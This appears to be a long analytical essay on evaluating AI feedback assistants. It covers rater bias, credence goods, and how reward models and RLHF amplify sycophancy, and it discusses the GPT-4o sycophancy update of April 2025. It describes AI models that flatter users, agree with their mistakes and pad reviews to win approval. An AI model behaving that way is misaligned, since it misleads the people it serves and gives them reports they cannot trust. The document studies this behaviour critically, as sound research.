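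The reviewers who helped build the tool knew its limits, had shaped it to suit their own work and probably wanted it to succeed. They can suggest improvements, but to find out how well it works, an evaluator should survey a random sample of later users, including those who have given up on it. Readers should be similarly cautious about funders' own accounts. Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a sensible test in which decision makers followed their usual process and saw the AI reports only before the final shortlisting. The funder, which was judging its own project, found that the reports included points its human reviewers had missed.

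In the other Portuguese programme, which helps companies expand abroad, the AI summarised applications. In an early test, reviewers wrote their summaries without AI, and the similarity between their summaries and the AI's was 0.77 out of a maximum of 1. Once reviewers had the tool, the similarity rose to 0.99. Copying the AI's summaries would also produce this increase, though Marques and colleagues present it as better alignment. To measure agreement fairly, an evaluator needs to collect the experts' opinions before they see the AI's.

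### What applicants think

Nobody seems to have published a survey of applicants who received AI feedback on research proposals. Thorne and colleagues had no applicants among their raters. *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025) mentions la Caixa's plans for an assistant that reviews proposals and for public access to its screening algorithm, but reports no reactions from applicants.

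The Portuguese home-energy programme offers a little indirect evidence, from applicants who were reacting to decisions rather than to comments on their work. The share who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the AI was introduced, which Marques and colleagues interpret as a sign of a better experience. That is possible, but the rate would also fall if reviewers had approved more claims.

The evidence is clearer that academics object to AI making the decision alone. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) describes their dismay after CRANE, a network that UKRI supports, used AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before anyone had read them. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that CRANE agreed within weeks to reassess all the applications. The same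 academics might still welcome AI comments on a draft.

Funders' rules may partly explain the lack of evidence. The European Research Council (ERC) forbids its reviewers to have AI assess a proposal's merit, and the ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) makes clear that the ban covers even a model on the reviewer's own computer. Much of the AI feedback on grants therefore probably comes from tools that applicants use before submitting. That is a good time to survey applicants, because no funding decision can yet influence their ratings.

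A university could give AI comments on draft proposals to a random half of its applicants, ask them to rate the comments immediately, and have outside experts score all the final versions without knowing which applicants had received comments. Weak agreement between experts is less of a problem here, because their personal opinions tend to average out over many proposals. In the four funding calls that Thelwall and colleagues studied, reviewers' scores had a standard deviation of a little over 0.8 on a six-point scale, so about 125 proposals in each group would usually be enough to detect an improvement of 0.3 points. Several universities might have to pool their applicants, but they could also check whether the applicants who liked their comments most ended up with better proposals.

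## Weighing the groups against one another

Recipients, supervisors and outside experts often disagree in their ratings, so an evaluator has to decide how much each group should count. The accuracy of a group's ratings is only one reason to give them weight.

### Evidence and claims

A statistician's view of the reading-programme paper counts as evidence because statisticians are usually right about such tests. If this one turned out to be careless, the evaluator would have less reason to listen. A student who found a comment humiliating, or couldn't follow it, deserves a hearing for a different reason. The student may not know whether the comment is correct, but the feedback is meant for the student, who has a claim to be served well, including with clarity and respect.

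Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a similar distinction for the people AI developers pay to compare a model's answers. Their judgments can matter as evidence, because of their content, or as authority, because of who made them. A claim is weaker than authority, so a patient can have a claim to good care without having authority over what an X-ray shows.

To find out whether a comment is correct, an evaluator should choose raters with relevant expertise and treat disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong. The evaluator can often go with the majority. To find out how recipients experience the feedback, the evaluator needs a representative sample of them and should keep their disagreement in the results. If 25 of 100 students find an assistant's tone humiliating, a majority vote would record the tone as fine.

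Coyne also warns that raters who get vague instructions will answer different questions. The seven-point scale in the NeurIPS 2022 study leaves room for this, because it reserves the top score for a review that either substantially helps authors improve the paper or brings information crucial to the decision. An author may be rating the help while an editor rates the information. Goldberg and colleagues estimated a common formula for how raters turned their opinions on four criteria into an overall score. Individual scores differed from the formula's results by about 0.45 points on average, so two people can agree about a review's strengths and still score it differently.

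Third parties affected by the work have a claim to be counted, but they usually don't get to rate the assistant. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among an AI agent, its user, its developer and society, and points out that a technology can favour one party at another's expense. The school official who buys the reading programme can't judge the statistical test, but does know how a useless programme would harm the district. Coyne notes that often only the people in a situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them. An evaluator could therefore ask software users, for example, which failures would hurt them most, and give those faults more weight in the planted-error test.

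### Should the recipient's satisfaction decide?

Some people would say that the recipient's satisfaction should be decisive, because the service is for the recipient. Adults know what they want from feedback and can ignore advice they don't like. If an author wants help only with wording, an assistant that insists on discussing the research design is not doing what the author asked. This view is convincing when nobody else depends on the work and the recipient can tell whether the feedback was any good. A hobbyist who wants and gets encouragement on a short story has received good service, even if a critic would have been harsher.

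The argument is less convincing for the reading-programme paper, even if we consider only the author's interests. The author wants to publish a correct result but gives a 5 to a review that leaves a serious mistake in place, and so is satisfied with poor service. This can happen whenever people can't judge the quality of what they get, a problem economists have studied for decades.

### Credence goods

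A *credence good* is one whose quality the buyer can't judge even after purchase. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. A shopper can inspect a coat before buying it and judge a wine after drinking it, but may never know whether a car needed the repair it got. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three ways in which a seller can take advantage of this, and each has a rough equivalent in feedback:

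| Problem | At the garage | In feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | The mechanic does too little, and the car is still faulty | The review praises a paper whose main test is wrong |
| Overtreatment | The mechanic replaces an engine that needed a small adjustment | The review demands experiments that the paper doesn't need |
| Overcharging | The mechanic bills for a part that nobody replaced | The review's length suggests a close reading that never took place |

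The comparison is loose, because an assistant doesn't earn money for each comment and can do all three without anyone intending it. But undertreatment may be even harder to notice in feedback than in car repair, because an author may never learn that a review missed something, while the owner of a badly repaired car finds out when it won't start.

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested whether buyers learn from experience to avoid bad sellers, using a laboratory market with 936 participants. Each buyer had a big or a small problem, and only the seller knew which. Sellers could provide an expensive treatment that solved either problem or a cheap one that solved only the small one. With no further rules, sellers undertreated 53% of the buyers who had a big problem, and the market achieved only 18% of the possible gains from trade.

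Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before left undertreatment about the same, at 56%. When buyers could also choose among competing sellers, the share who bought rose from 45% to 85%, but sellers served them no better. Undertreatment was 64%, and the market achieved 14% of the possible gains. Letting buyers see which treatment they had received hardly helped either, because they still didn't know which one they needed.

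Making sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem helped a great deal, and the market achieved 84% of the possible gains. Part of the improvement was automatic because the rule made undertreatment impossible, which no real law can do. But buyers' own experience was a poor substitute for the rule, even though they learned after each purchase whether the treatment had worked. Recipients of feedback often don't learn whether it worked, so there is even less reason to expect their ratings to drive out bad assistants.

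Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran similar markets with language models as sellers. These were generally less efficient than markets between people. Efficiency rose when human experts could delegate to a model and buyers could see the goal each expert had given it, because buyers avoided experts who had chosen self-interested goals. A company could likewise tell recipients whether it has set its assistant to look for serious faults or mainly to encourage them. However, the disclosed goals in the experiment were always the real ones, while a company may describe its own product inaccurately.

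Some evidence also favours customer ratings. For *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter sent undercover customers to German repair shops with laptops that wouldn't start because the researchers had loosened the memory modules. The correct repair was to push the modules back in. Shops with better online ratings charged less for this, although the ratings mostly reflected friendliness and whether the repair had worked. Satisfaction can therefore indicate honesty that customers can't observe. But this held only for reviews that Yelp considered reliable. Among the reviews it didn't recommend, better ratings went with higher prices.

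The link is probably weaker for AI feedback, because a developer can make an assistant friendlier without making it any better at finding errors.

Medicine allows a more direct comparison of recipients with experts. McGrath, Priestley and colleagues (2018), in *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians*, compared 223,715 patient reviews of 41,104 American doctors with a list of top doctors chosen by other physicians. Overall, patients rated the listed doctors no differently from the rest, though ratings did differ in four specialties. Patients may have been judging manner and waiting times while physicians judged skill, or the list may have reflected fame. An evaluator would need a separate measure of the doctors' results to tell which group was better at recognising good medicine.

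### When other people rely on the work

The opposite position is that recipients' satisfaction shouldn't be decisive, because others rely on the work. Vehicle emissions tests show what can go wrong when it is. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. A lenient test satisfies the driver, but the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which facility the driver uses next.

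In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared audits with independent measurements and found that 29% of the audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. For a random half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, had other inspectors recheck some of their readings, and later tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants' pollution fell too. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. An evaluator who plants errors does something similar to the rechecks.

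But feedback usually involves less conflict than an inspection. The owner of a polluting plant may prefer a false report, whereas most authors would want to know about a faulty test before publishing. The comparison fits best when the assistant's verdict serves as a certificate, for example if a journal accepts an AI check that the author chose and paid for. It fits much less when an author privately asks for comments on a draft.

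The recipient's experience still matters when others rely on the work. Readers benefit from a correct criticism only if the author reads, understands and acts on it. An assistant that finds every error but insults people will lose users, and then it can't help the people who rely on those users' work. The interests of third parties are a good reason to insist on correctness, but not to ignore complaints about tone or clarity.

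### How much random error matters

Authors might also deserve less weight if their ratings were simply noisier than other people's. Goldberg and colleagues estimated this at NeurIPS 2022 by applying Cortes and Lawrence's model of paper scores to the ratings of reviews:

rating = quality of the review + rater's leniency + noise

Noise includes personal opinions of a particular review. The researchers estimated the variance of each part, or how widely it spreads. With the variance of quality set to 1, the variance of noise is 1.467, and the variance of leniency is 0.780 for authors, 0.458 for meta-reviewers and 0.441 for external reviewers. Authors therefore differ more from one another in how generously they rate than meta-reviewers or external reviewers do.

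*Reliability* is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from quality. For one rating by an author, it is:

1 ÷ (1 + 0.780 + 1.467) = 0.31

Averaging the ratings of several independent people reduces the effects of leniency and noise. With five authors, we divide those two parts by five:

1 ÷ (1 + 2.247 ÷ 5) = 0.69

The same calculations for the other groups give:

| Raters | One rating | Average of five |
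|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Meta-reviewers | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| External reviewers | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Authors and external reviewers hardly differ in how reliable their ratings are. To reach a reliability of 0.9, an evaluator would need about 20 authors or 17 external reviewers. If random error were the only problem, the best combination of one rating from each would give the author's rating 46% of the weight and the external reviewer's 54%.

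These figures have some limits. Five coauthors aren't independent, because they have the same stake in the paper and have probably discussed the review. The model also defines quality as whatever raters tend to agree on, so if length impresses all of them, length counts as quality.

### Why more ratings don't remove outcome bias

The model has no term for the verdict, although authors rated favourable reviews 1.41 points higher than similar unfavourable ones. That gap is about 1.85 times the standard deviation of review quality, which is about 0.76 points on the same scale.

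Suppose that half of all reviews are favourable, that the verdict has nothing to do with a review's quality, and that the whole 1.41 points is bias. The verdict then moves each rating about 0.7 points up or down, which adds a variance of 0.86 on the scale where quality has a variance of 1. Averaging can't reduce this, because all the authors of a paper see the same verdict. Even with an unlimited number of author ratings, reliability could not exceed:

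1 ÷ (1 + 0.86) = 0.54

Three external reviewers would do better, at 0.61.

The same problem arises when evaluators compare whole assistants. Suppose two assistants are equally good, except that one recommends acceptance for 70% of papers and the other for 40%. Authors would rate the more generous assistant about 0.42 points higher. With 50 ratings of each, the standard error is about 0.27 points, so an evaluator might suspect that the gap is due to chance. With 5,000 ratings of each, the standard error is about 0.03 points, and the evaluator would be very confident, but wrong, that the more generous assistant is better.

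Comparing the scores one person gives two reviews is a good way to remove leniency, because a generous rater is generous to both. The reliability of one comparison is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.467) = 0.41, for both authors and experts. But outcome bias remains if only one of the reviews is favourable. Goldberg and colleagues measured that bias, 1.41 points, by comparing ratings from the same author. Under the assumptions above, even with no noise, authors would prefer the better review in only about a fifth of the cases where it was unfavourable.

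An evaluator can avoid this by comparing reviews with the same verdict, or by reporting authors' ratings of favourable and unfavourable reviews separately. The evaluator can also ask authors for their ratings before they know the verdict.

### Asking authors before they see the verdict

Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, propose releasing each review in two stages. Authors would first see the summary of their paper, its strengths and the reviewer's questions. They would rate how well the reviewer understood the paper and how constructive the questions were. They would see the weaknesses and scores only after submitting these ratings, which they could not then change.

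If authors rate their reviewers, reviewers might write long lists of strengths to please them. Kim, Lee and Lee suggest a length limit, and argue that describing a paper's strengths properly requires understanding it. They also acknowledge that the ratings may make reviewers harder to recruit, and recommend trying the system in a workshop or small conference track first.

A length limit won't stop flattery, since extravagant praise can fit in one sentence. Authors may also guess the verdict from a lukewarm summary. They never rate the weaknesses, so in the reading-programme example they would not rate the sentence about the faulty test. The method therefore can't measure whether a review finds serious faults, though it is a sensible way to find out whether the reviewer understood the paper.

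This method would be easier to use with an AI assistant than with human reviewers. The assistant can produce the whole review at once and hold back the second part until the author has answered two questions. Nobody needs to recruit the assistant or protect it from retaliation.

### A procedure for combining the ratings

The evaluator should start by asking each group only about things it can observe:

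| Group | What to ask | What to find out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Was each comment clear and respectful? Did any misread the work? | Whether the feedback missed a serious fault |
| Supervisors | Did it save time? Did it help with the decision? | Whether the decision was right |
| Outside experts | Is each comment correct and important? What is missing? | Whether a beginner could understand it |
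| Affected third parties | Which faults in the work would harm you most? | Whether the feedback found those faults |

If the feedback includes a verdict, recipients should answer as many of the evaluator's questions as possible before seeing the verdict. The evaluator should then report each group's answers separately, because a single average would mix evidence about correctness with complaints about service.

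Sometimes the evaluator still needs to combine opinions about correctness, for example to choose between two assistants. The weights should then come from the quality check. Suppose that people see pairs of reviews with the same verdict and length, only one of which catches a confirmed fault. Outside experts prefer that review 80% of the time and authors 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A standard rule for combining independent votes gives each voter a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds of being right:

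- expert: ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 1.39
- author: ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.20

One expert's preference should therefore count about as much as seven authors'. Even that may give authors too much weight when the verdicts differ, because they share a bias and their votes aren't independent. These weights apply only to correctness, so an expert can't outvote a student on whether the student understood a comment.

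When the groups disagree widely, the evaluator should read the feedback. Averaging a 6 and a 2 gives a 4, which hides the reason for the disagreement.

### An assistant that recipients love and experts don't

Imagine that a university offers an AI assistant to 200 researchers who are about to submit papers. On a seven-point scale, the authors give it 6.2 on average and outside experts give it 3.8. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

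The specific questions explain some of the difference. Authors found 94% of the comments clear and disputed only 3% as misreadings. The experts agreed that 90% of the comments were correct. But when the evaluator planted 20 serious errors in copies of the papers, the assistant found only four. The authors' praise for clarity and accuracy seems justified, but the university can't use it to judge how many serious errors the assistant misses.

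The evaluator then picks the 40 papers on which authors and experts disagreed most, and has a second expert read each one together with the feedback and the author's replies:

| Why they disagreed | Papers | Who was right |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant missed a serious fault that the author didn't know about | 22 | The expert |
| The expert disliked basic explanations that an inexperienced author needed | 10 | Both, about different things |
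| The expert wanted something that isn't customary in the author's field | 8 | The author |

The university shouldn't discard the authors' ratings. The authors identified eight cases in which the experts were wrong, and the ten inexperienced authors can reasonably expect explanations that an expert finds tedious. But the authors' enthusiasm can't make up for the 22 missed faults, because the people who would rely on those papers had no chance to rate the assistant.

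The university could reasonably keep offering the assistant as help with writing if it tells authors not to rely on the assistant to check their findings. The university should not tell journals or funders that a paper has passed an AI review. It should also tell the 22 authors about the faults before they submit.

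## What happens when recipient approval trains the assistant

The company that makes the university's assistant might want to train it on the 200 authors' ratings. A bias in those ratings leads to one wrong conclusion in an evaluation, but in training even a small bias can change most of what the assistant writes.

### Turning choices into rewards

For training, people usually choose between two outputs, and the reward model has to convert their choices into scores. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a reward, r, and assumes that only the difference between two rewards affects which output a person prefers:

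P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the rewards are equal, each output has a 50% chance of winning. If A's reward is 1 higher, A has a 73% chance, and if it is 2 higher, A has an 88% chance.

Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. If authors prefer a flattering review to an honest one 55% of the time, the flattering review ends up with a reward about 0.2 higher. If they prefer it 80% of the time, the difference is about 1.4. In both cases the reward model is working correctly, because it has learned what these authors like.

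### Turning rewards into behaviour

If developers trained the assistant only to get high rewards, it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. They therefore also penalise it for moving too far from the original model. The training aims for the largest possible value of:

average reward − (1 ÷ β) × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much training has changed the probabilities of different outputs. The number β sets the strength of the training. When β is small, the penalty keeps the assistant almost unchanged, and as β grows, the reward comes to dominate.

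This problem has an exact solution:

new probability = original probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the original model's outputs, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Real training moves the model toward this solution but only approximates it.

Suppose that 30% of an assistant's reviews contain undeserved praise, and that these reviews earn 1.4 more reward than the rest. The 1.4 comes from the NeurIPS authors, who rated favourable reviews 1.4 points higher. Treating rating points as reward units is only an assumption for illustration, but a plausible one. Those authors scored the favourable review higher in 82% of matched pairs, counting ties as half, and the Bradley–Terry formula would convert 82% into a reward lead of 1.5.

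At β = 1, the formula multiplies the 30% by exp(1.4), or 4.06, which gives 1.22. The other 70% keeps its weight of 0.70. The new share of undeserved praise is 1.22 ÷ (1.22 + 0.70), or 63%. Other values of β give:

| β | Extra weight on undeserved praise | Share of reviews that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | × 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | × 2.0 | 46% |
| 1 | × 4.1 | 63% |
| 2 | × 16.4 | 88% |

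These figures are exact only if every review with undeserved praise earns the same reward and every other review earns 1.4 less.

A much smaller bias can have the same effect if the training is stronger. When authors prefer flattery only 55% of the time, the share of flattering reviews rises from 30% to 76% at β = 10 and to 96% at β = 20. At that point the assistant has almost stopped writing honest reviews, even though the authors' preferences haven't changed and they still choose the honest review nearly half the time.

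### When a behaviour grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general condition for this growth. Let g equal 1 if an output shows some behaviour, such as undeserved praise, and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

change in the behaviour's share = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) ÷ Z

Cov is the covariance under the original model. It is positive when outputs with the behaviour have a higher exp(β × reward) on average than outputs without it, and training then makes the behaviour more common. If Cov is negative, training makes the behaviour rarer.

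For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance is p × (1 − p) times the difference between the average exp(β × reward) of outputs with the behaviour and that of outputs without it. Here p is the share of the original model's outputs that have the behaviour. In the example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.21 × 3.06, or 0.64. Dividing by Z, which is 1.92, gives a rise of about 33 percentage points, from 30% to 63%. If the original model never produces a behaviour, both p and the covariance are 0, so the behaviour can't grow in this way, however much people would like it.

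For weak training the condition is simpler. When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, so the change is approximately:

β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it)

At β = 0.1, this predicts a rise of 2.9 points in the example, and the exact rise is 3.0. A developer can predict the direction of weak training's effect just by knowing which kind of review earns more reward on average.

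That average depends on how strongly people prefer one kind of review, as well as how often. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in average reward between outputs with and without the behaviour equals the average log-odds that people prefer the output with it. A behaviour that narrowly wins most comparisons may therefore still earn a lower average reward if it loses the rest overwhelmingly.

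### Testing the theorem on reward models

Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favour answers that agree with a mistake. They used factual questions where the user leans towards a wrong answer, for example that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and conversations where the user challenges the model's first answer. For each question or conversation, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. The researchers then scored the answers with public reward models trained on human preferences.

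Truthful answers earned a higher average reward on most prompts, but on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that supported the user's mistake earned more. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

The researchers next tested whether the rewards predicted behaviour. They used *best-of-N* selection, where a model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N has much the same effect as a larger β. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. The model also agreed with mistakes more often after RLHF than before.

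Best-of-N selection is an especially clear example of how a tiny bias can matter. Suppose again that 30% of reviews contain undeserved praise, and that these all score slightly higher than the rest. The best of four reviews will then contain undeserved praise 76% of the time, and the best of eight 94% of the time. These rates are the same whether the lead is 1.4 or 0.01, because selection depends only on which review scores highest.

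The experiment is limited as evidence about feedback because it used questions with known answers, not essays or papers. The instructions to support the user may also have made the assistant's responses warmer, and the experiment did not control for length or tone, so some of the extra reward may have been for style. Companies often use much larger private reward models, which could behave differently.

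Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that rewards favor sycophancy more when people judge answers to their own questions, because they may believe the mistake behind the question. Recipients of feedback are an extreme case, since they judge comments on work they have already chosen to write or submit. The NeurIPS authors' outcome bias fits the conjecture. This is a good reason to be more careful with recipients' ratings than with ratings from people unconnected to the work.

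### Padding spreads in the same way

The theorem applies to any behaviour, including padding. In the NeurIPS trial, useless extra text raised ratings by 0.56 points. If we again treat rating points as reward units, and 30% of an assistant's reviews are padded, that share rises to 43% at β = 1, 57% at β = 2 and 88% at β = 5. Undeserved praise has two and a half times the rating advantage of padding, so padding needs training two and a half times as strong for the same effect.

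Padding and excessive kindness can also grow together. If they occur independently in the original model, 9% of its reviews have both faults. If their rewards also add up, that share rises to 50% at β = 2. Shapira and colleagues did not test padding, and the complaints about long AI reviews at AAAI-26 suggest that its reward would stop growing at some length. Training should then settle near that length, but the extra words would not necessarily be useful.

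### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a company training on approval and regretting it is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

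OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to memory and to how the model used fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

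Whether thumbs data makes a model more flattering can depend on how much weight it gets. Suppose the main reward gives flattering answers 1 point less than honest ones, and the thumbs data gives them 1.4 points more. If the developer takes a weighted average of the two, honest answers score higher as long as the thumbs data has less than about 42% of the weight. Above that, flattering answers score higher, and training makes them more common. A developer who had tested the thumbs data at 30% and found no problem could get a very different model at 50%. These numbers are invented. OpenAI did not give the real weights or a comparison without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much of the damage the thumbs data did.

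OpenAI's automatic tests of the model's behaviour before release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

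The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it partly measured the same thing as the new reward. If users favour flattery during training, they will probably favour it in the test as well, so the model passes because it flatters them. A company would make the same mistake if it trained a feedback assistant on authors' ratings and then surveyed authors to check the training. Testing whether the assistant finds planted errors would be much better, since an author's opinion can't affect the result.

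By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat problems like sycophancy as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI said in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help with feedback on work when people eventually find out whether the advice was good. But an author who never learns that a statistical test was wrong will be just as satisfied a year later.

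### Feedback on work that the user likes

Sycophancy in feedback was a known problem well before that update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had AI assistants comment on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems. Sometimes the user said they "really like" or "really dislike" the work. The assistants gave more positive feedback when users said they liked the work, even though the work was the same.

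Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated this test with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They ran it once with no special instructions and once with instructions to put accuracy before agreement. Another model compared each piece of feedback with the feedback on the same work without the remark. Leaving out ties, this is how often the remark made the feedback more positive:

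| User's remark about the work | No special instructions | Told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" it | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

A remark that made no difference would score about 50%. The instructions helped considerably with work the user liked, but hardly at all with work the user disliked. A student unhappy with a good draft could therefore get unfairly harsh comments. The percentages don't show how large the changes were, and some may have been only a friendlier opening sentence. An evaluator can easily run the same test on another assistant, and should check whether the remark also changes which faults the assistant mentions.

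Praise can be excessive even when the user gives no opinion. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's praise exceeded what the user deserved, given the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability. Calling a correct sum great work is fine for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. By this measure, praise was excessive in 15.1% of GPT-5.4's responses, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 29.0% of Qwen3 30B's and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. The last two figures are about the same as the 30% in the worked example.

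The averages combine very different rates for different subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users too much in 0.3% of its responses to chemistry questions and 41.9% of those on moral reasoning. GPT-5.4's rate on moral reasoning was 53.9%. Feedback on an essay's argument or a proposal's importance is probably closer to moral reasoning than to chemistry, because nobody can look up the right answer. The percentages also depend on whose standard for too much praise the researchers used. Two experienced schoolteachers who judged some of the responses agreed only moderately with each other, and less with the researchers.

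Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models, including some as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Despite the title, the questions concerned personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. One leading wording, "Luna is the better choice, right?", tended to make newer models less likely to say yes than a neutral question did. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

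The newer models seem to have learned to resist leading questions more than the user's preference itself. An evaluator who tests a feedback assistant only with "This is a good paper, right?" could easily conclude that the user's preference no longer affects its feedback.

### Where the sycophancy comes from

These results show that models flatter people, but not that they learned to do so from people's approval. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) looked for causes in three places: the choices people make between answers, the instructions for AI judges that replace those people, and the personal information an assistant sees when it answers. It separated deserved agreement from inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim, plan or piece of work that it should have questioned.

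The first analysis covered three datasets of people's choices between AI answers. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer. Chatbot Arena contains votes from ordinary users, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. A language model scored how much each answer agreed with the user.

| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
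|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest when the user's claim was valid. For valid claims about the user's own actions or work, the more agreeable answer led by 15.1 points in HH-RLHF and 11.5 in Chatbot Arena. The most worrying result was its 23.4-point lead for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, it trailed by 2.3 points on such claims, so the bias isn't inevitable.

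Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple claim that human choices teach models to flatter. The preference is small, but strong training can amplify it. Leaving out ties, people in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which corresponds to a lead in reward of about 0.35. If undeserved praise had that lead, its share would rise from 30% to 72% at β = 5. Much of the preference was for deserved agreement, which is more reassuring, but a reward model that can't distinguish good work from bad may still learn simply that people like agreement. The researchers warn of this but did not train a model on the choices to test it.

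The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with AI judges. The judges scored answers for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and some of their scoring instructions, written by another AI, rewarded answers that validated the user's views. Training with judges that favoured these values produced more inappropriate agreement than training with judges that favoured the opposite. The difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to cause trouble, whereas 20 random values had effects in both directions. A company that replaces authors with an AI judge and tells it to reward supportive feedback could therefore bring back the bias it wanted to avoid.

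The largest effect occurred without further training, when 14 models saw a short profile of the user just before a question. Their rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were artificial and stated each person's beliefs unusually clearly, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. But if a feedback assistant remembers its users, its planted-error test should be run with their profiles switched on.

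In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that approval is not the main cause of sycophancy. They measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training: predicting text, imitating sample answers, and learning from preferences. By the end of the imitation stage, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

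This is consistent with the theorem, which allows training to move a behaviour in either direction, but it means that a company can't make an assistant honest just by ignoring users' ratings. The result has two limitations. Larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote many of the sample answers, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from people's approval. Also, none of the tests concerned feedback on work. Parikh, who tested a larger open model in the same way, found that preference training more than doubled the effect of a stated preference, from 19 points to 42.

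### When approval makes the assistant better

Approval is also informative. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Authors can tell whether a comment is clear, whether it is relevant to their paper and whether it misreads an equation. If clear, relevant comments earn more reward than confusing ones, training will make them more common by the same mechanism that spreads flattery.

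More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version that put accuracy first got an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. The two versions told to be agreeable scored no higher than the ordinary one. A developer relying on these ratings could be steered away from the most accurate version, but would have no reason to make the ordinary one more flattering. The accuracy-first version's low rating may partly reflect its tone, which the study didn't separate from disagreement.

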